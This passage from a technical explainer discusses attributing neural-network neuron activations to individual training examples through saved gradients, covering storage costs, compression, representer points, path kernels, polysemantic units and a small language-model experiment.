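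*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* used per-passage gradients after crediting weight changes to whole batches failed. The program calculated and saved a gradient for each of the 20 passages in a batch, then added the gradients together to update the weights. The saved gradients were clean enough to link some neurons to particular words.

Running backpropagation once per example gives individual gradients but loses the advantage of batches. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using each example's inputs and error signals, which the computer already has before it adds up the batch. Nautival checked that gradients captured this way point in the same direction as those from running each example alone.

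Batch normalisation limits this remedy too. It makes each image's activations depend on the other images in the batch, so the gradient of one image's loss also flows back through the others, and the weight change can't be divided cleanly among them. Many language models use layer normalisation, which works within each example and so doesn't cause this problem.

### What a full record costs

The costs of Pfahler and Morik's VGG-16 archive can be compared with those of two other records:

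| | VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Protein graph network | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Pfahler and Morik | Pfahler and Morik | 2023 blog post |
| Saved item | Update from a one-class batch | Update from a one-class batch | Gradient of one passage |
| Model size | 129 MB | 7.1 MB | 12.2 million parameters |
| Number of saved items | 11,685 | 278,500 | About 293,000 |
| Storage | 1.5 TB | 1.9 TB | 882 GB |
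| Added training time | 453% | 54% | Not given |
| Time per explanation | 10 minutes | 66 minutes | Not given |

The graph network is much smaller than VGG-16 but made 24 times as many updates, so its archive is larger. Writing each update to disk takes less time for a small model, which explains the lower overhead during training. The program can save time on explanations by answering many questions in one reading of the archive.

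The 882 GB recorded for the language model covers only a small part of the model. The recording left out the layers that convert words to numbers and back, which hold most of the parameters. At four bytes per number, 882 GB is enough for about 750,000 parameters per passage, or 6% of the model. A complete record would have taken about 14 TB.

The post also estimates the storage needed for a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. It assumes 700 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, divided into passages of 1,000. That makes 700 million gradients of 700 GB each, or 490 exabytes. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in passages of 2,048, which would reduce the total to about 100 exabytes. Storing 490 exabytes would take 490 million one-terabyte disks for a single training run, though the post describes this amount as within reach of existing databases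 and calls storage "relatively cheap".

### Making the record smaller

Low-rank storage, the compression described earlier for fully connected layers, saves inputs and error signals instead of weight changes. It works because, for one image, every row in the table of weight changes is a multiple of the same list of inputs, which is what it means for a table to have rank one. A batch of 128 images gives a table of rank 128 at most, so low-rank storage still takes less space if the layer has thousands of inputs and outputs.

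Text is less convenient, because every token in a passage adds its own inputs and error signals. Liu and colleagues calculate that the exact short form saves space only if

tokens < (inputs × outputs) ÷ (inputs + outputs)

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs breaks even at 2,048 tokens. The blog post's model used 35-token passages, and many of its layers were 200 by 200, which break even at 100 tokens. For each of those layers, the program could have stored 14,000 numbers instead of 40,000 without losing any information.

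Random projection saves more but gives approximate results. Suppose a program wants the dot product of two gradients, which measures how strongly they pull the weights in the same direction. It normally multiplies the two entries for each weight and adds up the results. Instead, it can do the following:

1. Flip a coin for each weight to choose a plus or minus sign.
2. Apply the same signs to both gradients.
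3. Add up each gradient to get a single number, and multiply the two numbers.

The product contains the terms needed, which pair each weight with itself and keep their sign because two equal signs multiply to plus. It also contains terms that pair different weights, but these are as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel on average. One round of coin flips gives a very noisy estimate. Averaging many rounds makes it reliable, and the program stores only one number per round for each gradient. *GraSS* (2025) describes this as cutting storage from examples × parameters to examples × a much smaller number, and reduces the work further by leaving out most of the gradient's entries.

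Such projections usually mix the units of a layer. A program could avoid this by compressing only the inputs and saving each unit's error signal unchanged. It could then estimate how much an example's step added to a particular unit's pre-activation on a new input, but not which weight the example moved most.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, combine both ideas by projecting each gradient to a smaller table and storing only a low-rank version. For OLMo-3-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, this reduced storage from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes. They tested the retrieved examples by training the model on them for one more step and measuring how much more probable its original answer became. This gain fell only slightly, from 0.55% to 0.50%. With a larger projection, the gain rose to 0.99%, and storage was still less than half the original size. They also applied the method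 to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the same kind of storage to trace losses of safety in language models, with 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

But LoRIF computes each example's gradient once, on the finished model, so its archive doesn't show how the example changed the model during training. Some tools do work during training. Nautival's adds 11.3% to the time needed to fine-tune a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and it, too, covers only the added weights.

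A compromise is to save copies of the model at intervals and calculate the gradients later. Pruthi, Liu, Kale and Sundararajan did this in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), with a network trained for 270 passes through CIFAR-10 and a copy from every thirtieth pass. This method estimates the effect each example would have had at those points, but ignores the order in which the network saw the data. They consider ignoring the order an improvement in one sense, because it changes from run to run.

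## Is the example that changed a neuron most also the one that makes it fire?

The example that changed a neuron most is not necessarily the one that makes it fire, even if the program has attributed every weight change to the right example. A weight affects the neuron's activation in proportion to the input it multiplies, so an example can make large changes to weights that barely affect the neuron's response to a new input.

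In the earlier example with two cat photographs, training raised the ear weight only from 0.5 to 0.51. Most of the change to the unit came from the cat with folded ears, which changed the whisker weight. If a new photograph shows a cat with pointed ears and its whiskers hidden behind a sofa, the input is (1, 0) and the pre-activation is 0.51. Of this, 0.50 comes from the starting weights, 0.01 from the ordinary cat, and nothing from the cat with folded ears.

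### From a weight change to a contribution

Let h be the list of numbers that reaches the unit on the new input, and hₜ the list that reached it from the training example at step t. Under plain gradient descent with one example at a time, the update is

Δwₜ = −η δₜ hₜ

Apart from the bias, the unit's pre-activation is the inner product (another name for the dot product) of its weights and inputs, written ⟨w, h⟩. The update therefore adds the following amount to the pre-activation on the new input:

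⟨Δwₜ, h⟩ = −η δₜ ⟨hₜ, h⟩

This is the example's contribution. The size of the update, by comparison, is

‖Δwₜ‖ = η |δₜ| ‖hₜ‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). The new input h doesn't appear in this formula at all. Since an inner product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the lists, the two quantities are related like this:

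size of contribution = size of update × ‖h‖ × |cosine between hₜ and h|

The length of h is the same for every training example, so ranking examples by the size of their updates ignores only the cosine, but the cosine measures whether an example is related to the new input.

The earlier calculation with examples A, B and C shows the effect. Both weights started at zero, and the signed totals record what each example added to them. Multiplying each total by the matching input gives the contributions:

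| Example | Signed totals (weight 1, weight 2) | Contribution for h = (0.1, 1.0) | Contribution for h = (1.0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.30, 0.15 | 0.180 | 0.315 |
| C | 0, 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| Sum | 0.35, 0.45 | 0.485 | 0.395 |

For h = (0.1, 1.0), A has the largest absolute total, B has the largest signed total, and C makes the largest contribution. The contributions sum to 0.485, which is exactly the unit's pre-activation. For the other input, B contributes most and C least. A can't contribute most for any input with only positive values, because B always contributes at least six times as much as A for those inputs.

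This calculation requires only the signed totals. Khadivpour and Guzdial's program had them in its table at the end of training, apart from the mixing that Adam causes, but it kept only the ID of the top example for each weight. If it had kept the table, it could have produced a new ranking for every new level section. Absolute totals don't allow this because they lack the signs.

Contributions add up to the pre-activation but not to the activation. If a sigmoid unit has a pre-activation of 5, removing a contribution of 0.3 lowers the activation by only 0.002. The same contribution raises the activation by 0.07 if the pre-activation would otherwise be zero.

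### Ranking examples by contribution

Pfahler and Morik rank training examples by their contributions to a whole layer. Let W be the layer's table of weights and Δₜ the update at step t. If W is the sum of all the updates, then

W h = Δ₁h + Δ₂h + … + Δ_T h

Each term on the right is a list with one contribution per unit. To turn the list into a single score, the program takes its inner product with the layer's actual pre-activations:

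γₜ = ⟨W h, Δₜ h⟩

Suppose a layer has two units with pre-activations of 3 and 1. An update that adds 0.2 to the first unit scores 0.6, and an update that adds 0.5 to the second scores 0.5. The smaller update scores higher because its unit is more active. The program adds up each example's scores over all its passes and shows the examples with the highest totals.

They also use a cosine version, which divides γₜ by the lengths of both lists. It measures whether an update pushed the layer towards its final response, regardless of how hard. This version only makes sense for a layer, because the cosine for a single unit is always 1 or −1.

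In the VGG-16 network, the most influential training images changed with depth. For a photograph of a truck, the most influential images in the fourth layer were trucks seen from a similar angle. Cars had a strong influence in the tenth layer, and in the thirteenth the top images were trucks from many angles. This fits the usual view of image networks, in which early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to whole objects.

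But the top images alone would give the wrong impression of the fourth layer. When Pfahler and Morik plotted the contributions of all the training images, the classes looked much alike in that layer, and particular classes stood out only in later layers. The training procedure also makes it easier for the top images to match, because each batch contains a single class and its images share credit equally. A list of trucks therefore shows that truck batches mattered, but is weaker evidence about the individual photographs.

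The class plots helped debug the network that sorts graphs of interacting proteins into 37 taxonomic groups. In all but the last two layers, every class had nearly the same pattern of contributions. Pfahler and Morik suspected that the network gained nothing from its five graph convolution layers, so they trained a version with only one. It reached 71% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the original.

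As suspected, the extra depth was unnecessary in this case, but it took the second training run to show this. The plots alone were not enough evidence, because the early layers of VGG-16 also looked much the same for every class. A layer can detect edges that all later layers need without favouring any class.

### Large updates from early in training

In the fourteenth layer of VGG-16, the most influential images sometimes came from many different classes, which Pfahler and Morik admit would confuse a user. They traced these images to updates very early in training, when the network had learned almost nothing and its weights were changing quickly.

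The learning rate probably made this worse. It started at 0.01 and fell to a tenth of its value after every ten passes. Even if the gradients had stayed the same size, the first ten of the 35 passes would account for about 90% of all the movement. Gradients also tend to shrink as a network learns, so the real share was probably higher.

An early contribution can be calculated accurately and still explain the activation poorly. Suppose the first image raises a unit's pre-activation on the new input by 0.50, and ten later images each lower it by 0.04. The pre-activation ends up at 0.10, a fifth of the first image's contribution. The program would still show the first image, even though the later images undid most of its effect. An example's signed total accounts for reversals caused by that same example, as it did for A, but not for those caused by other examples.

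A program could start recording after the first few passes and treat the weights at that point as the starting weights. The sum would still be exact, but a larger part of each activation could not be attributed to any training example. Pfahler and Morik left a remedy to future work.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula above leaves out the starting weights, W₀. With them, it becomes

W h = W₀h + Δ₁h + Δ₂h + … + Δ_T h

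Pfahler and Morik drop the first term "in a slight abuse of notation". For the cat behind the sofa, this term supplied 98% of the pre-activation. The share will differ in a real network, but a program can easily calculate it and show the user when no training example accounts for much of the response.

Their formula also has no biases. A program can include them by treating the bias as a weight whose input is always 1, which changes an example's contribution to

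−η δₜ (⟨hₜ, h⟩ + 1)

Because of the added 1, every example with a nonzero error signal contributes something to every new input, even inputs it has nothing in common with.

A harder problem is that the earlier layers change during training. The program computes h with the finished network, but hₜ came from the network as it was at step t. Suppose a layer receives two features. Early in training, a truck produces the features (0.2, 0.9). By the end, the layers below have changed so that trucks produce (0.9, 0.1) and frogs produce (0.1, 0.9). For a new photograph of a frog, the inner products are:

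| Training image | Features | Inner product with the new frog |
|---|---|---|
| Truck, as the layer received it early in training | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.83 |
| The same truck, in the finished network | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Frog, in the finished network | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.82 |

The early truck matches the new frog as well as another frog would. This match is calculated correctly, because the truck did change the weight that frogs now use. But a user who compares the two photographs will see no resemblance, because only the network's old features for the truck resemble its current features for the frog. This may partly explain the mixed images in the fourteenth layer.

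The first layer doesn't have this problem because its inputs are the raw data, which don't change during training. But its inner products compare images pixel by pixel, and two pictures of the same object can have very different pixels.

### The dual form

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces this way of writing a layer to research from the 1960s. A layer usually stores a table of weights. In the dual form, it instead stores its starting weights and the input and error signal of every training example, and computes its output by comparing the new input with all the stored ones. Both forms give exactly the same output. If a new input has an inner product of zero with every stored input, the output depends only on the starting weights.

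They tested the idea on a network with two hidden layers that reads handwritten digits. Training took 3,000 steps with batches of 128, so each layer had 384,000 stored inputs. For each test image, they computed the inner products with all of these inputs and added them up by class, leaving out the error signals. Then they checked whether the class with the highest sum was the network's answer:

| Layer | Matches the answer when the network is right | Matches the answer when the network is wrong | Matches the true label when the network is wrong |
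|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Last | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

With ten classes, guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The inner products therefore carry a lot of information about the network's output, including when it is wrong. Individual examples were less reliable. For one image of a 6, some of the highest-scoring training images were zeros, although the sixes had the highest total score.

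When Irie and colleagues also multiplied each inner product by the length of the example's error signals, they found no consistent pattern. They suspect this is because the length ignores whether each signal is positive or negative. Absolute totals also ignore sign, and they leave out the inner product.

In another experiment, a network trained on digits was then trained on photographs of clothes, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The contributions from the digits all remained in the weights, but the new ones from the clothes interfered with them. In one case the network classified a 1 as a 3, apparently because the digit matched stored images of dresses, which had the same label number as the digit 3. Subtracting every contribution from the clothes would restore the original digit network exactly.

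### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split up the pre-activations of a network's last layer without any record of training. Their method needs a penalty on large weights, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights, and training has to reach a point where the weights no longer move. At that point, the examples' pull on each weight exactly balances the penalty's pull towards zero, which makes each weight a sum of the examples' pulls. For n training examples, the pre-activation of an output unit is then the sum of the terms

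−(1 / 2λn) δᵢ ⟨fᵢ, f⟩

Here fᵢ and f are the features that the last layer receives from training example i and from the new input. The formula has the same form as the contribution of an update, with 1/(2λn) in place of the learning rate, but the error signal and both sets of features come from the finished network. The starting weights, large early updates and drift in the earlier layers therefore don't matter.

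Representer points give zero weight to an example that the network has learned perfectly, because its error signal is zero, no matter how much the example changed the network earlier in training. They explain how the training data keep the final weights in place, but not how the weights got there.

Most trained networks don't meet the conditions exactly. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) notes that the last layer's weights may not be a weighted sum of the training features. Yeh and colleagues handle this by fitting a new last layer to imitate the old one. For a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, the fitting took less than a minute, and the new layer's outputs correlated almost perfectly with the original's. But the explanation then describes the new layer, and two sets of weights can produce nearly the same outputs for different reasons.

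Yeh and colleagues call a training example "excitatory" if its term in the sum is positive and "inhibitory" if it is negative, and they show both kinds to the user. The inhibitory examples helped them understand a mistake in a network that recognises animals. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest inhibitory examples. These images contained antelopes but were labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant, so the network had learned from them not to answer "antelope". Showing only the example with the largest positive term would not have revealed this.

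### Following the output through every step

A decomposition can also account for changes in the earlier layers. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, adds up how much each training example changed the network's output on the new input at the moment of each update. For a very small step on one example, the change is

−η L′ ⟨∇y(x), ∇y(xₜ)⟩

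L′ is the rate at which the loss on the training example changes with the output. The two gradients list how fast the outputs for the new input x and the training example xₜ change with each weight. Adding up the changes in the output for x over all of training gives what Domingos calls the path kernel form, in which the network's output is its starting output plus a sum of comparisons with the training examples.

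The same reasoning applies to the pre-activation of a hidden unit and can give a very different answer from the decomposition of a single layer. Suppose a chain of two weights, u and v, turns an input of 1 into a pre-activation of u × v. Both weights start at 0.5. Example P raises v to 1.0, and then example Q raises u to 2.0, so the pre-activation ends at 2.0.

| Source | Splitting up the last weight in the finished network | Following the pre-activation step by step |
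|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| P | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0 | 1.50 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Both columns add up correctly. The first shows which examples set the unit's own weights, given what the unit now receives. The second shows which examples raised the unit's response to this input, including those that acted through earlier layers. A user who asks what the network learned that led to an activation probably wants the second, but the lookup method records only changes to the unit's own weights.

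Domingos concludes that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, which store their training data and answer by comparing new inputs with it. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) point out that this form is hard to interpret because each training example's coefficient also depends on the new input, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine it is fixed. They prefer to leave the formula as a sum over time, which avoids this problem and keeps each comparison tied to a moment in training.

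The formula is also exact only for infinitely small steps. Suppose u and v both start at 1 and a single step raises both to 1.5. Their product rises by 1.25, but the gradients at the start of the step predict a rise of 1.0. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) finds that such errors are significant at normal step sizes. It removes them by averaging the new input's gradient over the whole step while keeping the training example's gradient fixed. For u and v, this gives exactly 1.25.

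*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the result to training with random batches, momentum and Adam. Its formulas describe the average output over many random runs, with an error proportional to the learning rate. This is useful for theory, but explaining why one particular network responded as it did requires the record of that network's training run.

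Following the output exactly takes much more computation than multiplying stored totals by an input, because the program has to compute gradients for the new input at every step. Pruthi and colleagues approximate the same sum with less computation by using saved copies of the model.

### When size still wins

Including the inner product doesn't fully solve the problem of large updates. An example whose update is a hundred times as large as another's contributes twice as much even if its cosine is only a fiftieth of the other's. Gradient sizes within one training set can differ by several orders of magnitude, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022).

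*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 ways of finding the training example most relevant to a prediction. Five use gradients from the finished model, and the other nine compare the raw inputs or the activations of hidden layers. One test checked whether the chosen example had the class that the model predicted. Inner products of gradients passed 70% of the time on average, and cosines of gradients passed 99.6%. The scores fell to 40% and 75% in a harder test, where the chosen example had to belong to the same hidden subclass, such as "cat" within a group of several kinds of image. The inner products failed because they repeatedly selected a few training examples with extremely large gradients, whatever their class.

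*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) found similar repetition with influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a training example more or less weight. It collected the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. These 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different images. Dividing each influence by the example's overall effect on the model raised the number to 26,430. The selected images also became more typical, with the model giving their labels an average probability of 0.93 instead of 0.51.

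Other researchers have used the same remedy. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), cosine similarity returned images that looked like the test image, while influence functions often returned outliers. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes scaling all gradients to the same length so that a few outliers don't appear as top examples for many queries.

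These results favour cosines for finding an example that looks relevant, but they don't show that the example did more to produce the response. Suppose a fourth example, D, had changed the two weights in the earlier calculation by only 0.0001 and 0.001. D's change would have a cosine of 1 with the input (0.1, 1.0), higher than C's 0.995, but it would contribute only 0.001 to the pre-activation, or about 0.2% of it.

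Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, likewise stress that large gradients have large effects on a model. They object that existing estimates rely so heavily on gradient size that they overlook important examples with small gradients. Also, if a network confuses trucks with cars, it may have learned to do so from an image of a car, in which case the right explanation would fail a test that requires a truck.

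A program could use both measures, ranking examples by contribution and showing each one's cosine and share of the pre-activation. C's share is 62%, but the calculation has only three examples. Chen and colleagues estimated the influence of training text on components of small language models, using an inner product restricted to each component's own weights. The most influential tenth of the text accounted for up to half of the total influence. Because the rest is spread over so much text, the top example in a real network may account for very little of the response, even when the program has ranked it correctly.

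## Does a single neuron mean enough to be explained this way?

Even a perfect ranking of training examples explains only why one unit was active. The user wants to know why the network gave its answer, so the explanation also depends on which unit the program picks. The lookup method assumes that the most active unit matters for the output and that one training example can show what that unit responds to.

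### A very active unit can have little effect

Khadivpour and Guzdial write that the most active filter can be considered the most important part of its layer for the input at hand, and cite earlier research for it. But activation only measures how strongly a unit responded. Its effect on the output also depends on the weights that carry the activation onwards. Here are three units that feed directly into an output:

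| | Activation | Weight to the output | Amount added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Unit 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Unit 3 | 4 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The lookup method would pick unit 1, which has the smallest effect of the three. Unit 3 has ten times the effect of unit 1, and it lowers the output.

The size of an activation can even be arbitrary. The leaky ReLU in the Mario network multiplies positive sums by one constant and negative sums by another, so multiplying a filter's weights and bias by ten would make its activation ten times as large. If the weights applied to its output were also divided by ten, the network would give the same answer to every input, but the program might select this filter for inputs where it previously selected another.

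For units further from the output, a program can estimate the effect with a gradient:

effect ≈ activation × rate at which the output changes with the activation

The assumption that a single neuron means enough to be explained is safe in the last layer of a classifier, where the most active unit is the network's answer by definition. It is much less safe in the first layer, which Khadivpour and Guzdial used for their Mario levels.

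Research on language models now mostly selects units by their estimated effect. These models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which contain ordinary units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They ranked units with a refined version of the formula above, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activation. Keeping about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 feed-forward units was enough to preserve its preference almost completely. Even for this simple rule of grammar, the lookup method would explain only one of those 200 units.

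Switching off important units can also have little effect. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, tested three small language models on fact-checking, textual inference and common-sense questions. For each input, they switched off the 100 units with the highest estimated effect. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, at least 94% of predictions stayed the same, and in the other two about 68% did. They conclude that much of the models' knowledge lies outside the feed-forward units.

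Another possible reason is that units stand in for one another. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of units that repeatedly matter together. One group has six units in six different layers, and makes the model predict words that start with a vowel after "an". To see how the six work together, they switched off nearly all the other feed-forward units in those layers and then removed members of the group in every combination. They measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predicted probabilities don't change at all:

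| Members of the group left on | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and its best partner | 0.07 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest of the six units produces most of the group's effect on its own, but removing it makes almost no difference because the other five compensate. An explanation based on this unit would omit those five, each of which has its own training history and may have been changed most by a different training example. Some groups lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

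These compact groups also cover only part of what the model does. With up to 128 units per group, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Their search may have missed some groups, so the true share could be higher.

### Units with several meanings

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. The combinations overlap, so a single unit helps represent several concepts.

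Polysemantic units are a particular problem for a fixed lookup table. If a photograph of a car changed the cat-and-car unit most, the program will show that car for every cat that activates the unit. Ranking examples by contribution helps because a car and a cat usually activate different inputs to the unit. The car may have greatly changed the weights for headlights but still contribute almost nothing to the unit's response to a cat.

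Even a single unit's positive and negative activations can have separate meanings. Many recent language models use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums and can produce large values of either sign. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that strong positive and negative activations of such a unit come from nearly unrelated patterns in its input. The paper therefore counts each unit twice, once per sign. A program that picks units by the size of their activation and keeps one top example for each would give the same explanation for both patterns.

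An automated test also measured how consistent a unit's meaning is. The texts that activated a unit most strongly were about as coherent as those for features learned by a separate program, but the units did noticeably worse when the texts came from their whole range of activations. A unit's top examples can therefore hide what it responds to at moderate strength. The lookup method checks only whether a unit's activation is higher than those of the other units, not whether it is high for that unit.

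One remedy is to give each unit several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this, whereas most earlier tools gave only one. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that methods that explain a neuron in a single pass struggle to capture its different meanings. An explanation based on training examples could show several examples for each unit, grouped by the kind of input on which they changed its activation.

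Researchers disagree about how common arbitrary mixtures are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that most apparent mixtures have a common theme that researchers had missed. His main example is a well-known neuron in an image network that fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata thinks this neuron detects pointed shapes, because it also fires for foxes and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. He judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the language model GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. For the newer model Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is about 90% of "neuron poles", which seems to mean a neuron's positive and negative sides counted separately.

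Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi adds that the 90% can't be compared directly with the 1.7% of neurons that an earlier project by Cammarata interpreted in GPT-2 XL.

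If Cammarata is right, single neurons are better targets for explanation than most researchers believed. But a single training example would often convey their meaning poorly. For a neuron that detects pointed shapes, the front of a car could correctly explain the response to a fox, but most users would think it was a mistake. Another of his examples is a language neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". The passage that changed this neuron most might contain none of the words in the text that activates it now.

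A concept can also be spread over many units, none of which stands for it alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, uses three polysemantic units in one layer, rather than a dedicated "red" unit, when it translates the Russian word for "red". In an extreme case, a concept could be spread evenly over all 200 units of a layer. If the concept's activation vector has length 1, each unit has an activation of only 1/√200, or about 0.07. An unrelated unit with an activation of 0.3 would then be the most active, and the program would explain that unit instead.

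### What a record of training revealed in a small language model

*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, the 2023 experiment that saved a gradient for every passage, is the most direct test of whether a training record can reveal what units do. It used a language model with three layers, trained on Wikipedia articles from the data set WikiText2. The model has 1,200 feed-forward units, two sets of 200 in each layer. The analysis went as follows:

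1. At each training step, find the weights that changed most, about 0.13% of the model.
2. For each of these weights, collect all the passages that caused such large changes.
3. Look for words that are unusually frequent in these passages compared with the whole training text.
4. Combine the results for weights that belong to the same unit.
5. Switch the unit off by setting its weights to zero, and check whether the model's predictions of these words change.

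Step 3 took several attempts. Ranking words by how often they occurred returned "the" and "of", while ranking them by relative frequency returned rare fragments that occurred only three or four times. The version that worked excluded words below a minimum number of occurrences, selected from the rest by relative frequency, and then chose the most common of those. For one weight in the last layer, it returned "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer", all related to sport.

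The method flagged 46 units and linked 23 of them to particular words. That is 1.92% of the feed-forward units, and all 23 are in the last layer. For several units, the experiment compared the flagged words with the effect of switching the unit off:

| Unit in the last layer | Flagged word | Predictions involving the word | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | war | 232 | 56% |
| 181 | number | 24 | 75% |
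| 173 | film | 55 | 56% |
| 173 | first | 330 | 38% |
| 78 | season | 130 | 14% |
| 78 | game | 211 | 13% |

A prediction involves a word if the model chose that word with the unit on, with the unit off, or both. Turning off unit 96 changed 130 of the 232 predictions involving "war".

This shows that unit 96 affects predictions involving "war", but not that this is its only or main function. Switching the unit off also changed 56% of the 25 predictions involving "brigade" and all seven involving "kakapo", a flightless parrot, though the method had flagged neither word. The test also reused the passages that had led to the flagged words, and the post gives no results for randomly chosen units. The evidence would be stronger if the test had used new text and if switching off other units in the layer had changed "war" less often.

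The post reports that activations alone would not have revealed unit 96, which was not among the ten highest or ten lowest units by average activation for "war". If that comparison is sound, the training record revealed a unit that a standard search through the finished network had missed.

The comparison may have a technical flaw, though. The post assigns weights to units by their column in the weight table, but PyTorch, the software it used, normally gives each output unit a row, so the weights in one column share an input. The weights of "unit 96" would then pass on the activation of a hidden unit, while the activations listed for the same part of the layer would come from the layer's outputs, so the post would have compared two different units with the same number.

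### A unit that holds a word back

When unit 96 was off, the model typically started to predict "war" where it had predicted something else, so the unit seems to suppress that word. In all five examples the post prints, "war" replaced the marker for an unknown word.

It may seem odd that passages containing "war" would build such a unit, but the update rule allows it. A language model gives every word a score, which it turns into a probability p. When the word does come next, the loss changes with its score at a rate of p − 1, so training raises the score. When another word comes next, the rate is p, so training lowers it. Suppose "war" is the next word once in a passage, and the model gives it a probability of 0.4. At five other places in the same passage, the model gives "war" a probability of 0.3, but a different word follows. The sum is

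(0.4 − 1) + 5 × 0.3 = +0.9

A passage about a war may lead the model to predict "war" too often. Gradient descent then lowers the score for "war", even though the passage contains the word, and this could produce a neuron that suppresses it.

Units with this role are common in larger models. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify their groups, and it labeled 19.5% of them as suppressing particular words. These groups are concentrated in the last layers. In one example, switching off two units raised the probability of "fractions" from 21% to 74%.

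A passage about war could therefore mislead a user about unit 96, much as the handwritten 5 could about the answer "3". Here, knowing the sign of a weight change wouldn't prevent the mistake, because the unit's effect on each word depends on the weights that come after it. A program would have to trace the unit's influence to the output and tell the user whether the unit raised or lowered the answer.

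### Where the experiment failed

The same model also contains a clearly polysemantic unit, meaning one with many meanings. Switching off unit 173 changed predictions of 28 words, including "episode", "church", "album", "university" and "storm". The training record had flagged 18 of them in advance, the experiment's best result for a single unit. But no single passage could explain a unit with such varied effects. "War" is also among the 28 words, and the post links it to a third unit as well, so one word in this small model depends on several units.

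Other units also affected predictions of words that were not flagged in the record. Unit 181, for example, affected predictions of "few", "single", "large" and "second" as well as the flagged word "number". The unit probably deals with quantities in general.

The post's list of flagged units contains only three from the first layer and none from the second. Switching off one of the three changed predictions of 330 words, of which the record had flagged only eight, mostly digits. Units in early layers may prepare information for later ones, which would make their effect on any particular word hard to recognise. The selection rule also contributes to the shortage of early units, because it picks the largest changes in the whole model, and a layer whose weights change in smaller steps will rarely appear.

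The experiment could not explain attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that decide which words exchange information. Switching off units in these heads usually made the model repeat one word with no apparent connection to the training passages. According to the post, the method would also miss a concept spread thinly over many units, because each weight would change too little to stand out.

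Showing the user one example has another limitation. The single passage that changed the sports-related weight most might well have had nothing to do with sport. The word counts for that weight imply that more than 1,200 passages were collected for it, counting repeats. The four sports words occur 117 times in total, so fewer than one passage in ten contains any of them. The theme became visible only after the program had compared the whole collection with the rest of the training text.

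Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a large model. Robert Krzyzanowski, who ran it, reported on the funding site Manifund that he had hit an engineering bottleneck in scaling up the approach. By 2024 he was working mainly on sparse autoencoders, a way to find better units than single neurons.

### Features instead of neurons

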